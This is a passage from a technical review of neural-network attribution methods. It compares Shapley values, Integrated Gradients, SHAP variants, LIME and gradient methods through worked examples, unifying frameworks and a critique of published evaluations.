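Shapley values and Integrated Gradients differ for x1·x2² at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. Either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so whichever is added second gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2). Integrated Gradients averages the partial derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to the input, where both features equal α. These derivatives are α² and 2α², which average to 1/3 and 2/3 as α goes from 0 to 1. x2 gets twice as much credit as x1 because it is squared.

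The two are nevertheless closely related through the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for costs that depend on continuous quantities. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the link by splitting each feature into m small steps and treating every step as a player. The steps of different features can then join in any mixture. For x1·x2², the total score of x1 is 1/3 + 1/(6m):

| Steps per feature | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
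|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| Infinitely many (Integrated Gradients) | 0.333 | 0.667 |

When the features move in many small steps taken in random order, they almost always advance at nearly the same pace, so the walk stays close to the diagonal. For a smooth model, the attributions converge to Integrated Gradients as the steps shrink.

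Integrated Gradients and Shapley values each have a property that the other lacks. If a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients divides the output in proportion to the feature values. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), it gives (180, 36), a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are (170, 46). If a model never decreases as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its Shapley value, but it can lower its Integrated Gradients attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi show that each property, together with a shared list of conditions, uniquely determines the corresponding method, but they do not say which method is better.

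### Where the other product methods agree and SHAP does not

Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP against human judgement with a story about three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 and won a joint prize equal to the highest score, 5. The first man adds 5 to the prize if he is counted before the second man and 1 if he is counted after, while the second adds 4 if he is counted before the first and 0 if he is counted after. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0 for the three men. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

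The maximum function has no biases and is homogeneous, so from a zero baseline Integrated Gradients equals the input times the gradient, which is (5, 0, 0). LRP-Z gives the same result. Only SHAP credits the second man, who would have won the prize if the first had been absent. Removing the biases from a network therefore makes most of the product group agree exactly, but does not make SHAP agree with them.

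The example network shows the same separation with more than one baseline. From (2, 2), both units stay active in every order, and the Shapley values are (1, −3), the same as Integrated Gradients. Averaging over the two baselines gives:

| Baselines | SHAP | Integrated or Expected Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| (2, 2) | (1, −3) | (1, −3) |
| Both, averaged | (1.75, −0.75) | (1.25, −0.25) |

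In the last row, the methods agree on the total and on the signs, but not on the amounts.

### GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP

Some methods with "SHAP" in their names don't necessarily return Shapley values. For example, GradientSHAP in Captum, a library of attribution methods for neural networks, is a version of Expected Gradients that, according to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, computes each sample from a noisy copy of the input.

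Captum describes the result as an approximation of SHAP values. Without the noise, the approximation is exact on average for models whose features do not interact. But on the example network with the two baselines above, GradientSHAP would approach (1.25, −0.25) rather than (1.75, −0.75), no matter how many samples it drew.

DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT. It originally used a single average baseline, which *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) rejects as incorrect for nonlinear models. It now usually averages its results over many baselines. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) justifies this by rewriting SHAP values as an average over single baselines.

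*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls DeepSHAP's results biased estimates of marginal Shapley values. This is more accurate than Sarpong and Commey's claim that DeepSHAP is exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline. The example network is a counterexample to their claim, because with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, 2.5), while the Shapley values are (2.5, 1.5).

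On a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule equals Expected Gradients. Along the straight line from a baseline to the input, each hidden unit's weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so the average slope of its activation function is the change in its output divided by the change in its weighted sum. DeepLIFT uses this same ratio in place of the slope. In deeper networks, the weighted sums in later layers no longer change at a constant rate, and the two methods can differ.

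DeepSHAP's scores can also depend on how a programmer writes the model. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline. If the network first multiplies x1 by x2, DeepSHAP gives half the credit to x3 and a quarter each to x1 and x2. If it first multiplies x2 by x3, x1 gets half the credit instead. Each input's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases.

### An impossibility theorem for SHAP and Integrated Gradients

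*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Its definition of Integrated Gradients allows a distribution of baselines, so the limit also applies to Expected Gradients. The theorem covers every method that is complete and "linear". Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

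Even with a single feature, a complete method can fail to distinguish a model that is increasing at the input from one that is decreasing. Consider the models |x − 0.5| and −|x − 0.5| at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. Each model has the same output at the input as at the baseline, so any complete method gives the feature a score of zero. The gradient does distinguish them, since it is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

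The general proof works in a similar way. It leaves the model's behaviour near the input unchanged and alters the model farther away, where the baseline has some weight, until the score takes any desired value. Two models can then behave differently near the input and have the same score. This requires two premises:

- The feature is continuous near the input, and the baseline distribution puts some weight outside the interval in which the user wants to know the model's behaviour.
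- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", from the scores alone. Any decision rule has a worst-case probability of being right for each behaviour, which is its probability on the model where it does worst. Under the theorem, these two probabilities sum to at most 1, and a coin toss already reaches that sum.

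Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that the gradient always detects whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes. As printed, the claim is too strong because it uses one size of change for a whole class of models. However small that size is, a rich class contains a model that is flat at the input but steep just beyond it. For any single differentiable model, though, the gradient describes the response to small enough changes.

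The theorem concerns the worst model, so trained networks could still be better behaved. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions could predict either which way the output would move or whether it would move unusually far. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to guessing. Each image feature was a single pixel, so the test was hard and gives little evidence of how well the methods identify larger regions.

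The tasks arguably favour the gradient, because they concern the response to fairly small changes. SHAP measures a contribution relative to a baseline, and the theorem does not show that this contribution is wrong. The theorem is also weaker than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they cite it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Complete and linear methods exist, but the theorem limits what a user can infer from their scores.

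The objection does not help people who read contributions as sensitivities. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect. The theorem does not formally cover binary features, but the inference is unsafe for them too. For example, a model might return 1 if exactly one of two features is on, and 0 otherwise. When both are on, each has a Shapley value of zero, although switching off either one raises the output from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, which tests the feature's effect directly but can take thousands of runs.

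The experiments also provide evidence about the grouping. They used a version of LIME that added Gaussian noise to the feature values, much like C-LIME. LIME, the gradient and SmoothGrad all did better than chance on the tabular tasks where the methods differed. SHAP performed like Integrated Gradients.

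## Attribution as local function approximation

Methods in both groups can be described as perturbing the input, fitting a linear model to the network's outputs, and using the fitted weights as scores. Han and colleagues show this for eight attribution methods. Methods that add noise to the features return slopes, while methods that scale the features or switch them off return contributions. LIME and KernelSHAP therefore belong in the same group as Integrated Gradients, not the gradient.

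### The framework

An explanation, in this framework, is the linear model g that best fits the model f around the input x. The user chooses a random perturbation ξ, a way to combine it with x (addition or multiplication) and a loss that measures the mismatch. The explanation is the g that minimizes

average over ξ of loss(f, g, x, ξ)

Han and colleagues call a loss valid if this average is zero exactly when f and g agree at every perturbed input. Squared error is valid. They also use a gradient-matching loss,

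‖∇f − ∇g‖²

where both gradients are with respect to ξ. This loss ignores constants, so it determines the weights of g but not its constant term.

| Method | Perturbed input | Loss | Scale of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Squared error | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching | Gradient |
| Gradient | Input plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Gradient matching | Gradient |
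| Integrated Gradients | Input times a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | Input times gradient |
| Input times gradient | Input times a factor between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | Gradient matching | Input times gradient |
| LIME | Features on or off, weighted by LIME's kernel | Squared error | Input times gradient |
| KernelSHAP | Features on or off, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error | Input times gradient |
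| Occlusion | One feature off at a time | Squared error on the drop in output | Input times gradient |

### Deriving the two groups

The gradient of f at x + ξ varies with the noise, while the gradient of g is always its weight vector w. The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean, so the best w is the average gradient at the noisy inputs, which is SmoothGrad. As explained earlier, this average approaches the gradient at x as the noise shrinks, and C-LIME arrives at the same average by minimizing squared error.

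Scaling perturbs the input by multiplying each feature xi by a factor ξi. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to ξi is xi times the partial derivative at the scaled point. The best weight is again a mean, equal to xi times the average partial derivative. If all the factors share one value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this weight is the Integrated Gradients attribution with a zero baseline.

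Narrowing the range to between a and 1 moves the samples towards the input. On the example network at (3, 1), the scores are (1.5, 2.5) for a = 0 and (2, 2.67) for a = 0.1. From a = 0.25 onwards they are (3, 3), which equals the input times the gradient, because no unit turns on or off along the rest of the line.

The paper defines the factor ξ as a single number in its summary table but as a vector in its proof. If ξ is a single number, there is only one derivative to match, so the loss determines only the sum of the weights. If ξ is a vector with independent entries, the samples would fill the whole box between zero and the input, and the example network would get (2.5, 2.5), which sums to 5 instead of 4. The result holds if the entries share one random value but one differentiates with respect to each entry separately.

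The recipe also covers two methods that Han and colleagues do not discuss. Expected Gradients uses a random baseline x′ and perturbs the input to x′ + ξ · (x − x′). The same chain rule then gives the average of (xi − x′i) times the slope. VarGrad is the error that remains after SmoothGrad's fit, not a fitted weight, because the lowest possible average loss is the sum of the variances of the noisy partial derivatives. On the example network with σ = 2, this sum is 0.68 + 0.68 = 1.36.

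For LIME and KernelSHAP, the equivalence holds almost by definition, because both already fit a linear model to on/off variables. But Han and colleagues write the linear model without a constant, while LIME normally fits one. With equal weights on all four masks, the coefficients for the example network are (2, 1) without a constant and (2.5, 1.5) with one.

Occlusion fits this framework less well. Each of its perturbations selects a single feature, but the linear model has to match the drop in output when that feature is removed, rather than the output at the perturbed input. For the example network, ordinary squared error on the same perturbations would give attributions of (1, 0), the network's outputs when each feature is on alone, instead of occlusion's (4, 3). Occlusion's loss is therefore not valid by the paper's definition.

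### Which variable the linear model takes

The main text and the appendix of the paper define the gradient-matching loss differently, which determines whether the input appears in the scores. In the main text, the linear model takes the perturbed input, so its value is the sum of wi · xi · ξi and its derivative with respect to ξi is wi · xi. Matching this derivative to xi times the slope makes wi the average slope, without the factor xi, so the theorem about Integrated Gradients would be false under this definition.

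In the appendix's proof, the linear model takes ξ itself, so its derivative is wi. The best wi is xi times the average slope, as the theorem requires. Han and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that scaling and switching methods implicitly use this version. They add that the other version would turn Integrated Gradients into a plain average of gradients, and would turn the input times the gradient into the gradient alone.

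The table applies both versions to the example network at (3, 1), with a zero baseline.

| Method | Linear model takes the factors or switches | Linear model takes the feature values |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | (3, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 2.5) |
| Binary LIME, equal weights | (2.5, 1.5) | (0.83, 1.5) |
| Occlusion | (4, 3) | (1.33, 3) |

The usual methods return the scores in the middle column. With added noise, the choice between ξ and x + ξ makes no difference, because they differ only by the constant x.

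Whether the fitted weights are slopes or contributions depends more on the linear model's inputs than on the kind of noise. The weights are slopes if the inputs are the feature values, and contributions if the inputs are the fraction of each feature that is present. For example, suppose we multiply each feature by 1 plus a little Gaussian noise and use the relative changes as the linear model's inputs. The fitted weights then approach the input times the gradient, although the noise is Gaussian and the fit is as local as C-LIME's.

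This also limits a broader claim about LIME. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) writes LIME as a weighted least-squares fit on simplified variables and credits Tan and colleagues with showing that the same equation covers SmoothGrad and the gradient. The equation can cover them if the simplified variables are noisy feature values, but not if they are on/off switches for features.

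Sorting attribution methods by technique hides whether they approximate the gradient or the input times the gradient. Zhang and colleagues, whose team includes Han and Lakkaraju, restate the local function approximation framework, but their own classification still lists LIME and C-LIME together under linear approximation.

### The model recovery test

Han and colleagues propose a test for choosing between methods. If the model being explained is of the same simple type as g, some setting of the method's noise should make g equal to the model. When the model is linear, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return its weights. The other five methods fail because they return the weights times the input.

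On continuous data, they therefore recommend methods that add noise, or versions of Integrated Gradients and input times gradient without the multiplication. This advice suits someone who wants to know slopes. But the test favors methods that approximate the gradient, because a correct list of contributions fails it. For the flat-price model, (240, −20) is exactly what each feature adds to the price relative to zero, but only (3, −1) passes the test.

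Giving LIME's linear model the feature values as input would fix the linear case, provided no feature is zero. Multiplying a zero feature by any factor leaves it at zero, so the data cannot determine its weight.

Switching can also fail when both the model and g are nonlinear. Han and colleagues use sums of sine functions as an example. At x = 1, sin(x) and sin(2.14x) are both about 0.84, and both are 0 when x is switched off, so the two functions can't be distinguished by fitting g to these two points.

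For binary data, the paper recommends LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, because slopes between 0 and 1 have no meaning. These methods also require every feature to be 1 in the input, because they cannot turn a zero into a one. For features with several discrete values, the paper finds none of the eight methods suitable and suggests designing a new one with noise suited to such features.

### No free lunch

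Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any linear model can achieve over the whole input domain. By the paper's no free lunch theorem, however well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

The proof starts from the point in the domain where the explanation has its largest loss. This loss is at least d, because no linear model has a worst-case loss below d. The new neighbourhood is then the straight line from the input to that point.

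For example, suppose we explain the model ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, at x = 0.5. The linear function g(x) = x matches the model exactly for all positive x. The best linear function over the whole interval is x/2 + 1/4. Its largest error is 1/4, so d is 1/16 under squared error. At x = −1, g is off by 1, so its loss there is 1.

The theorem holds for any type of model or data, but it is vacuous when d = 0, as for a linear model. It also sets no limit on how far the new neighbourhood extends. It proves that a linear explanation of a nonlinear model is inaccurate somewhere, but not that it is inaccurate anywhere the user cares about, or that two given methods disagree.

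Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to ask for the best explanation before specifying a neighbourhood. That advice is sound even without the theorem. Sarpong and Commey describe locality as a modelling assumption rather than a matter of geometry. They point to MAPLE, a relative of LIME that adds no noise. MAPLE uses a tree ensemble to decide which training examples count as close to the input, then fits its linear model to those examples.

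### Experiments on two tables

Han and colleagues tested the framework on two tabular datasets. One has 2,938 records on countries from 2000 to 2015, with 20 continuous features, for predicting life expectancy. The other has 9,871 applications for home equity credit, with 24 features, for predicting whether the applicant paid without falling 90 days behind.

The researchers trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks on each dataset. The networks had three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units, with tanh activations for life expectancy and ReLU for credit. The researchers explained each model's predictions on 100 random test examples with seven of the eight methods, omitting C-LIME. They computed each attribution once with Captum and once by fitting a linear model as the framework prescribes, using 1,000 perturbations for the sampling methods.

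The two versions of each method gave very similar scores. The methods also formed two clusters. One contained the gradient and SmoothGrad, and the other contained the input times the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. The pattern was similar when distance was measured by the sum of absolute differences and by the angle between attributions, so it does not come only from the difference in size between the gradient and the input times the gradient.

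In another experiment, they applied the recovery test to the linear regression. The gradient and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights, and the other five methods returned the weights times the input. The logistic regression gave similar results.

They also checked how well each method identified unimportant features, by altering the lowest-scoring ones and measuring how little the output changed. When they set these features to zero, the five product-scale methods did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark that sets features to zero therefore has a built-in bias towards the product-scale methods.

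These experiments are a weak test of the clusters on nonlinear models, because the networks only slightly outperformed the regressions. On life expectancy, the linear regression had a mean squared error of 9.80 × 10⁻⁵ on test data, and the networks had between 8.11 × 10⁻⁵ and 8.23 × 10⁻⁵. On credit, the regression was 74% accurate and every network was 75% accurate. The networks may have been nearly linear, and on a linear model with a zero baseline the methods in each cluster agree exactly.

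### Methods that fall outside

A best-fitting linear model depends only on the outputs of f or their derivatives, so two networks that compute the same function must get the same explanation. Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT, LRP and guided backpropagation because they can break this rule. On ReLU networks, however, LRP-Z with biases in the denominator equals the input times the gradient, so it need not be excluded.

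A more serious problem with guided backpropagation is that its map cannot approximate the model in any neighbourhood. The method passes back only positive signals at each ReLU, and earlier theoretical work found that the resulting map largely reproduces the input, whatever the model has learned. The paper excludes Grad-CAM, which scores image regions using a late layer, for similar reasons.

Absolute gradients also fail. One can write a loss whose best weights are the average absolute gradients, but the loss is not valid because those weights are never negative, so they cannot match a linear model that has negative weights.

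### Taylor interactions

Two other unifying accounts start from the model's output instead of a fitted approximation. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) expands the output as a Taylor series around a baseline. Each term is a constant times powers of the features' differences from the baseline. Terms with one feature are its independent effects, and terms with several are interactions. An attribution method is then a rule for dividing these terms among the features.

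Most of the methods give a feature all of its independent effects and differ only on interactions. Take the single term x1²·x2·x3² at (1, 1, 1), with a zero baseline, where the output is 1:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Input times gradient | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

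Shapley values divide the term equally among its features, Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, and occlusion gives the whole term to each feature. This is why SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave different attributions for x1·x2² in the previous section.

The last row of the table differs from the paper's own account. Deng and colleagues describe the input times the gradient as keeping one first-order term and ignoring the rest. But their proof for this method expands the model around the input, whereas their proofs for the other methods expand it around the baseline. When the model is expanded around a zero baseline, differentiating a term with respect to a feature and multiplying by that feature gives the original term times the feature's exponent. The input times the gradient therefore overcounts terms instead of ignoring them.

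This matters for the three principles Deng and colleagues use to judge the methods, which are that an attribution should cover nearly the whole expansion, assign no effect to unrelated features and distribute each effect exactly once. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients satisfy all three. Deng and colleagues find that the input times the gradient and LRP-ε fail on coverage, but with one common baseline the input times the gradient would fail on exact distribution, as occlusion does.

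With only first- and second-order terms, the formulas had an error of 0.82% for Integrated Gradients, 0.90% for Expected Gradients, 1.18% for Shapley values and 2.46% for occlusion on a three-layer sigmoid network trained on handwritten digits. However, the baseline was the input plus a random perturbation. If the perturbation was small, those terms were bound to be enough, and an ordinary black baseline could require many more orders.

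A ReLU network has no Taylor series across its switching points. Deng and colleagues suggest using softplus networks instead, but LRP-ε fails on them.

### Functional ANOVA

Fumagalli and colleagues avoid derivatives by using functional ANOVA, which splits a function into a constant, an effect for each feature and an effect for each combination of features. It requires only the model's outputs with some features absent. On the example network with a zero baseline, the output is 0 with both features absent, 1 with only x1 present, 0 with only x2 present and 4 with both. The individual effects are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, and the interaction is the remaining 3.

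They distinguish three ways to score a feature. The pure effect ignores interactions, which gives (1, 0). The partial effect is the Shapley value, which splits the interaction equally and gives (2.5, 1.5). The full effect counts the whole interaction for both features and gives (4, 3), the same as occlusion.

The choice can change a score's sign. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's sentiment rating of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect, while its partial and full effects were positive because it reverses the meaning of "bad".

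Like SHAP values, the decomposition depends on how one fills in absent features. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with a fixed baseline, the effects equal sums of Taylor terms if the series exists. Han and colleagues' formulas don't allow this choice, because they multiply absent features by zero, which always sets them to zero.

Explaining Integrated Gradients requires the finer Taylor account. On the example network, the method assigns 0.5 of the interaction to x1 and 2.5 to x2, and the total of 3 does not determine this split. The framework of Fumagalli and colleagues therefore covers gradient methods only in part, and they say it does not fully cover LIME either.

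Of the three accounts, only function approximation includes the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, so the split between the groups follows only from that account. The other two explain why methods in the input-times-gradient group still disagree.

| Account | Puts together | Separates | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local function approximation | Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | These five from the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME | DeepLIFT, LRP, the choice of baseline |
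| Taylor interactions | Input times gradient and LRP-ε on ReLU networks | Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, by how they divide interactions | The gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME |
| Functional ANOVA | Shapley values and occlusion, as summaries of the same effects | Versions of SHAP, by how they fill in absent features | LIME and gradient methods, in part |

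## How similar the methods are when measured

Most published comparisons test each attribution method against something else, such as a mask or the effect of removing features, rather than comparing two methods' attribution scores directly. Two methods can do equally well on such a test with very different attribution scores. The few direct comparisons mostly separate methods that estimate slopes from methods that estimate contributions, and they group SHAP with Integrated Gradients rather than with the gradient.

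### The randomization test behind the grouping

Adebayo and colleagues took a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the top down, until the whole network was random. After each step, they compared every method's maps for 200 images with its maps from the trained network. They reasoned that a method that explains the network should return a different map once the network has lost what it learned.

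They measured similarity in two main ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels, and they computed it both with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch. For two patches A and B it is

(2·μA·μB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1) · (2·σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2)

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, and σAB is the covariance of the two patches. C1 and C2 are constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps have an SSIM of 1. If the patches have the same mean and variance and the constants are negligible, SSIM equals their correlation.

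Six methods were barely sensitive to the weights of the upper layers: Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and LRP-SPAF, an LRP composite with the flat rule at the pixels. Adebayo and colleagues note that this fits Sixt and colleagues' proof that some of these rules lose the information in the upper layers. The methods in the two proposed groups were more sensitive to these weights.

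Expected Gradients is an exception because the researchers left it out of this test to save computation. They report VGG-16 scores for it in a different test, which is hard to reconcile with the omission. Those scores are the same as for input times gradient, with an SSIM of 0.64 and a rank correlation of −0.0025.

The randomization test compares each method only with itself. It can show that two methods both respond to the weights, but not that their maps look alike. The two groups describe the methods that passed the test, but the evidence for this grouping has to come from elsewhere.

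### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise does extremely well on this test. If the patch means are fixed and negative covariances are excluded, the expected size of the SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. Two independent noise maps have zero covariance, so a method that returned random numbers would appear to respond strongly to the weights. Rescaling the maps first doesn't prevent this.

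This matters for the grouping because the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise. Binder and colleagues add that input times gradient contains the same noise, and that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients contain less of it. The test may therefore have favoured methods in both groups partly because they are noisy.

Their other main objection is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a feature, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should keep giving it a low score. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomized the rest with five different seeds. Their LRP maps still gave low scores to a lake and to grass, and picked out faces, hats and the outline of a fish. On ResNet-34, the class scores before and after they randomized a layer remained correlated, because skip connections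 carry signals around that layer.

Another test replaced image patches with blurred ones and measured how the prediction changed. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three under randomization.

Earlier critics had found that Integrated Gradients fails the test if one discards the signs of the scores but passes if one keeps them. Other researchers found that the same method can pass or fail depending on the model and the task.

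The test arguably still works as a filter, even if it should not rank the methods that pass. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pass/fail check and leaves it out of the benchmark because it does not measure quality. Even Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should respond to the network's parameters. Their argument about the lower layers explains why maps stay partly similar, but not why they would be nearly identical for a cat and a dog, as Sixt and colleagues found for the α = 1, β = 0 rule.

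Most of the team behind the 2022 critique had also helped introduce LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't affect the proof about noise, which anyone can check. Adebayo and colleagues used the test both to find which methods can reveal accidentally re-initialized weights and to narrow the list of methods for their user study. Noise is a serious problem for the second use because it can also pass the test, so passing is weak evidence that the remaining methods have anything in common.

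### Scores against a mask

In another experiment from the 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues scored every method numerically. They trained a small image network on birds pasted onto a sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network still told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when the pictures had no animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. They compared each method's maps for 190 images with two masks. The first mask gives full credit to the background and none to the animal. The second multiplies the first by the method's own map of the background without the animal.

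| Method | Proposed group | SSIM with first mask | SSIM with second mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| VarGrad | Gradient | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| LIME | Gradient | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | Gradient | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Input times gradient | Product | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | Product | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Expected Gradients | Product | 0.63 | 0.85 |
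| LRP-ε | Product | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Neither | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| LRP-SPAF | Neither | 0.69 | 0.85 |

With the first mask, the gradient group, apart from VarGrad, scores between 0.58 and 0.63, and the product group scores between 0.63 and 0.70. These scores appear to support the grouping, but sorting methods by them would also put Guided Backpropagation in the gradient group and LRP-SPAF in the product group, although both had failed the randomization test.

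Two different maps can have the same score because they can resemble the mask in different places. Suppose the first two pixels of a four-pixel picture are background, so the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). One method returns (1, 0, 0, 0) and another returns (0, 1, 0, 0). If we treat the picture as one patch and ignore the constants, each map has an SSIM of 0.46 with the mask, but the maps have an SSIM of −0.33 with each other.

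The scores guarantee little about how similar two maps are to each other. If the scores were plain correlations, two maps that each correlate with the mask at r could have a correlation with each other as low as 2r² − 1. For r = 0.62, the gradient's score, this minimum is −0.23. To guarantee a correlation of at least 0.9 between the two maps, r would have to be about 0.975.

Unequal scores are more informative than equal ones, because identical maps would score the same on the same images. LRP-ε and input times gradient should give nearly identical maps on a ReLU network, but they score 0.65 and 0.69. The difference could come from the software's value of ε, the absolute value in the paper's formula for input times gradient, or the sigmoid at the end of the network.

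The second mask is even less suitable for comparing methods, because it is different for each method. VarGrad's value rises from 0.075 to 0.98, which means only that its maps hardly change when someone removes the animal.

Whether two maps count as similar can depend on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues computed attribution maps for pictures of clothes using two networks, one trained on clothes and the other on handwritten digits. The gradient maps from the two networks had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001. For input times gradient, the values were 0.71 and 0.002. The maps looked alike, probably because both had large empty areas, but their pixel rankings were unrelated. A high SSIM is therefore weak evidence that two methods assign high importance to the same pixels.

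### What 54 people made of the maps

In the same paper's user study, participants saw dog photographs, a model's predictions and maps from one of three methods. They rated how ready the model was for sale on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the mean ratings for a sound model and for one that had learned to recognize breeds by the photographs' backgrounds.

| Maps shown | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds | Difference |
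|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

People clearly preferred the sound model with the gradient and SmoothGrad, but rated the faulty model slightly higher with Integrated Gradients. The ratings for the gradient and SmoothGrad did not differ significantly on either model, while those for Integrated Gradients differed from both. The gradient and SmoothGrad ratings also did not differ significantly on a third model, trained on random labels.

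This pattern matches the grouping but is indirect evidence. Participants mostly relied on the predictions rather than the maps, and a nonsignificant difference does not prove that two methods are interchangeable. Integrated Gradients was also the only method from the product group, so its unusual ratings could come from the multiplication by the input, the black baseline or how the maps looked in the chosen colours.

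### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues proposed a test for contributions called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the scores sum to the drop in output from setting all of them to zero. If n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline, which Integrated Gradients satisfies. If n is 1, it is the definition of occlusion.

A method usually can't satisfy the condition for every n. On the example network at (3, 1), Sensitivity-1 requires scores of (4, 3), the drops from removing each feature alone, but Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to sum to 4. One score per feature can't represent an effect that depends on both features.

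On a linear model with the output a1·x1 + … + an·xn + b and a zero baseline, the methods no longer conflict. As earlier sections showed, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients both give feature i the score ai·xi. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT, LRP-ε with a negligible ε, and occlusion give the same score. Without nonlinear activations, the modified gradients of DeepLIFT and LRP-ε equal the ordinary gradient. Occlusion subtracts the output without feature i from the full output, which leaves only ai·xi.

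For any set of features, these scores add up to the drop in output from removing the set, so all five contribution methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. The five methods agree on a linear model, giving (240, −20) here, but the plain gradient gives (3, −1).

The methods can satisfy the condition for all n even when the model does not behave linearly, although Ancona and colleagues also claim that they cannot. For example, a network can compute the nonlinear function |x1| + x2 as ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) + x2, and all five methods still give scores of |x1| and x2. Ancona and colleagues assume in their proof that a nonlinear model must contain two features that interact, but a model can also be nonlinear in each feature separately.

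They measured how closely each method met the condition on real networks. They drew 100 random sets of n features, computed the correlation between the summed scores and the drops in output, and averaged it over about a thousand inputs. They repeated this for values of n from 1 to about 80% of the features. The networks included handwritten-digit classifiers with four different activation functions, a network for the small CIFAR-10 photographs, Inception V3, and two models that classified film reviews.

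Occlusion did best for small sets and got worse as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave nearly identical results on most networks. LRP-ε matched input times gradient on ReLU networks, as the equality proof implies. On a digit classifier with tanh units, input times gradient came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect.

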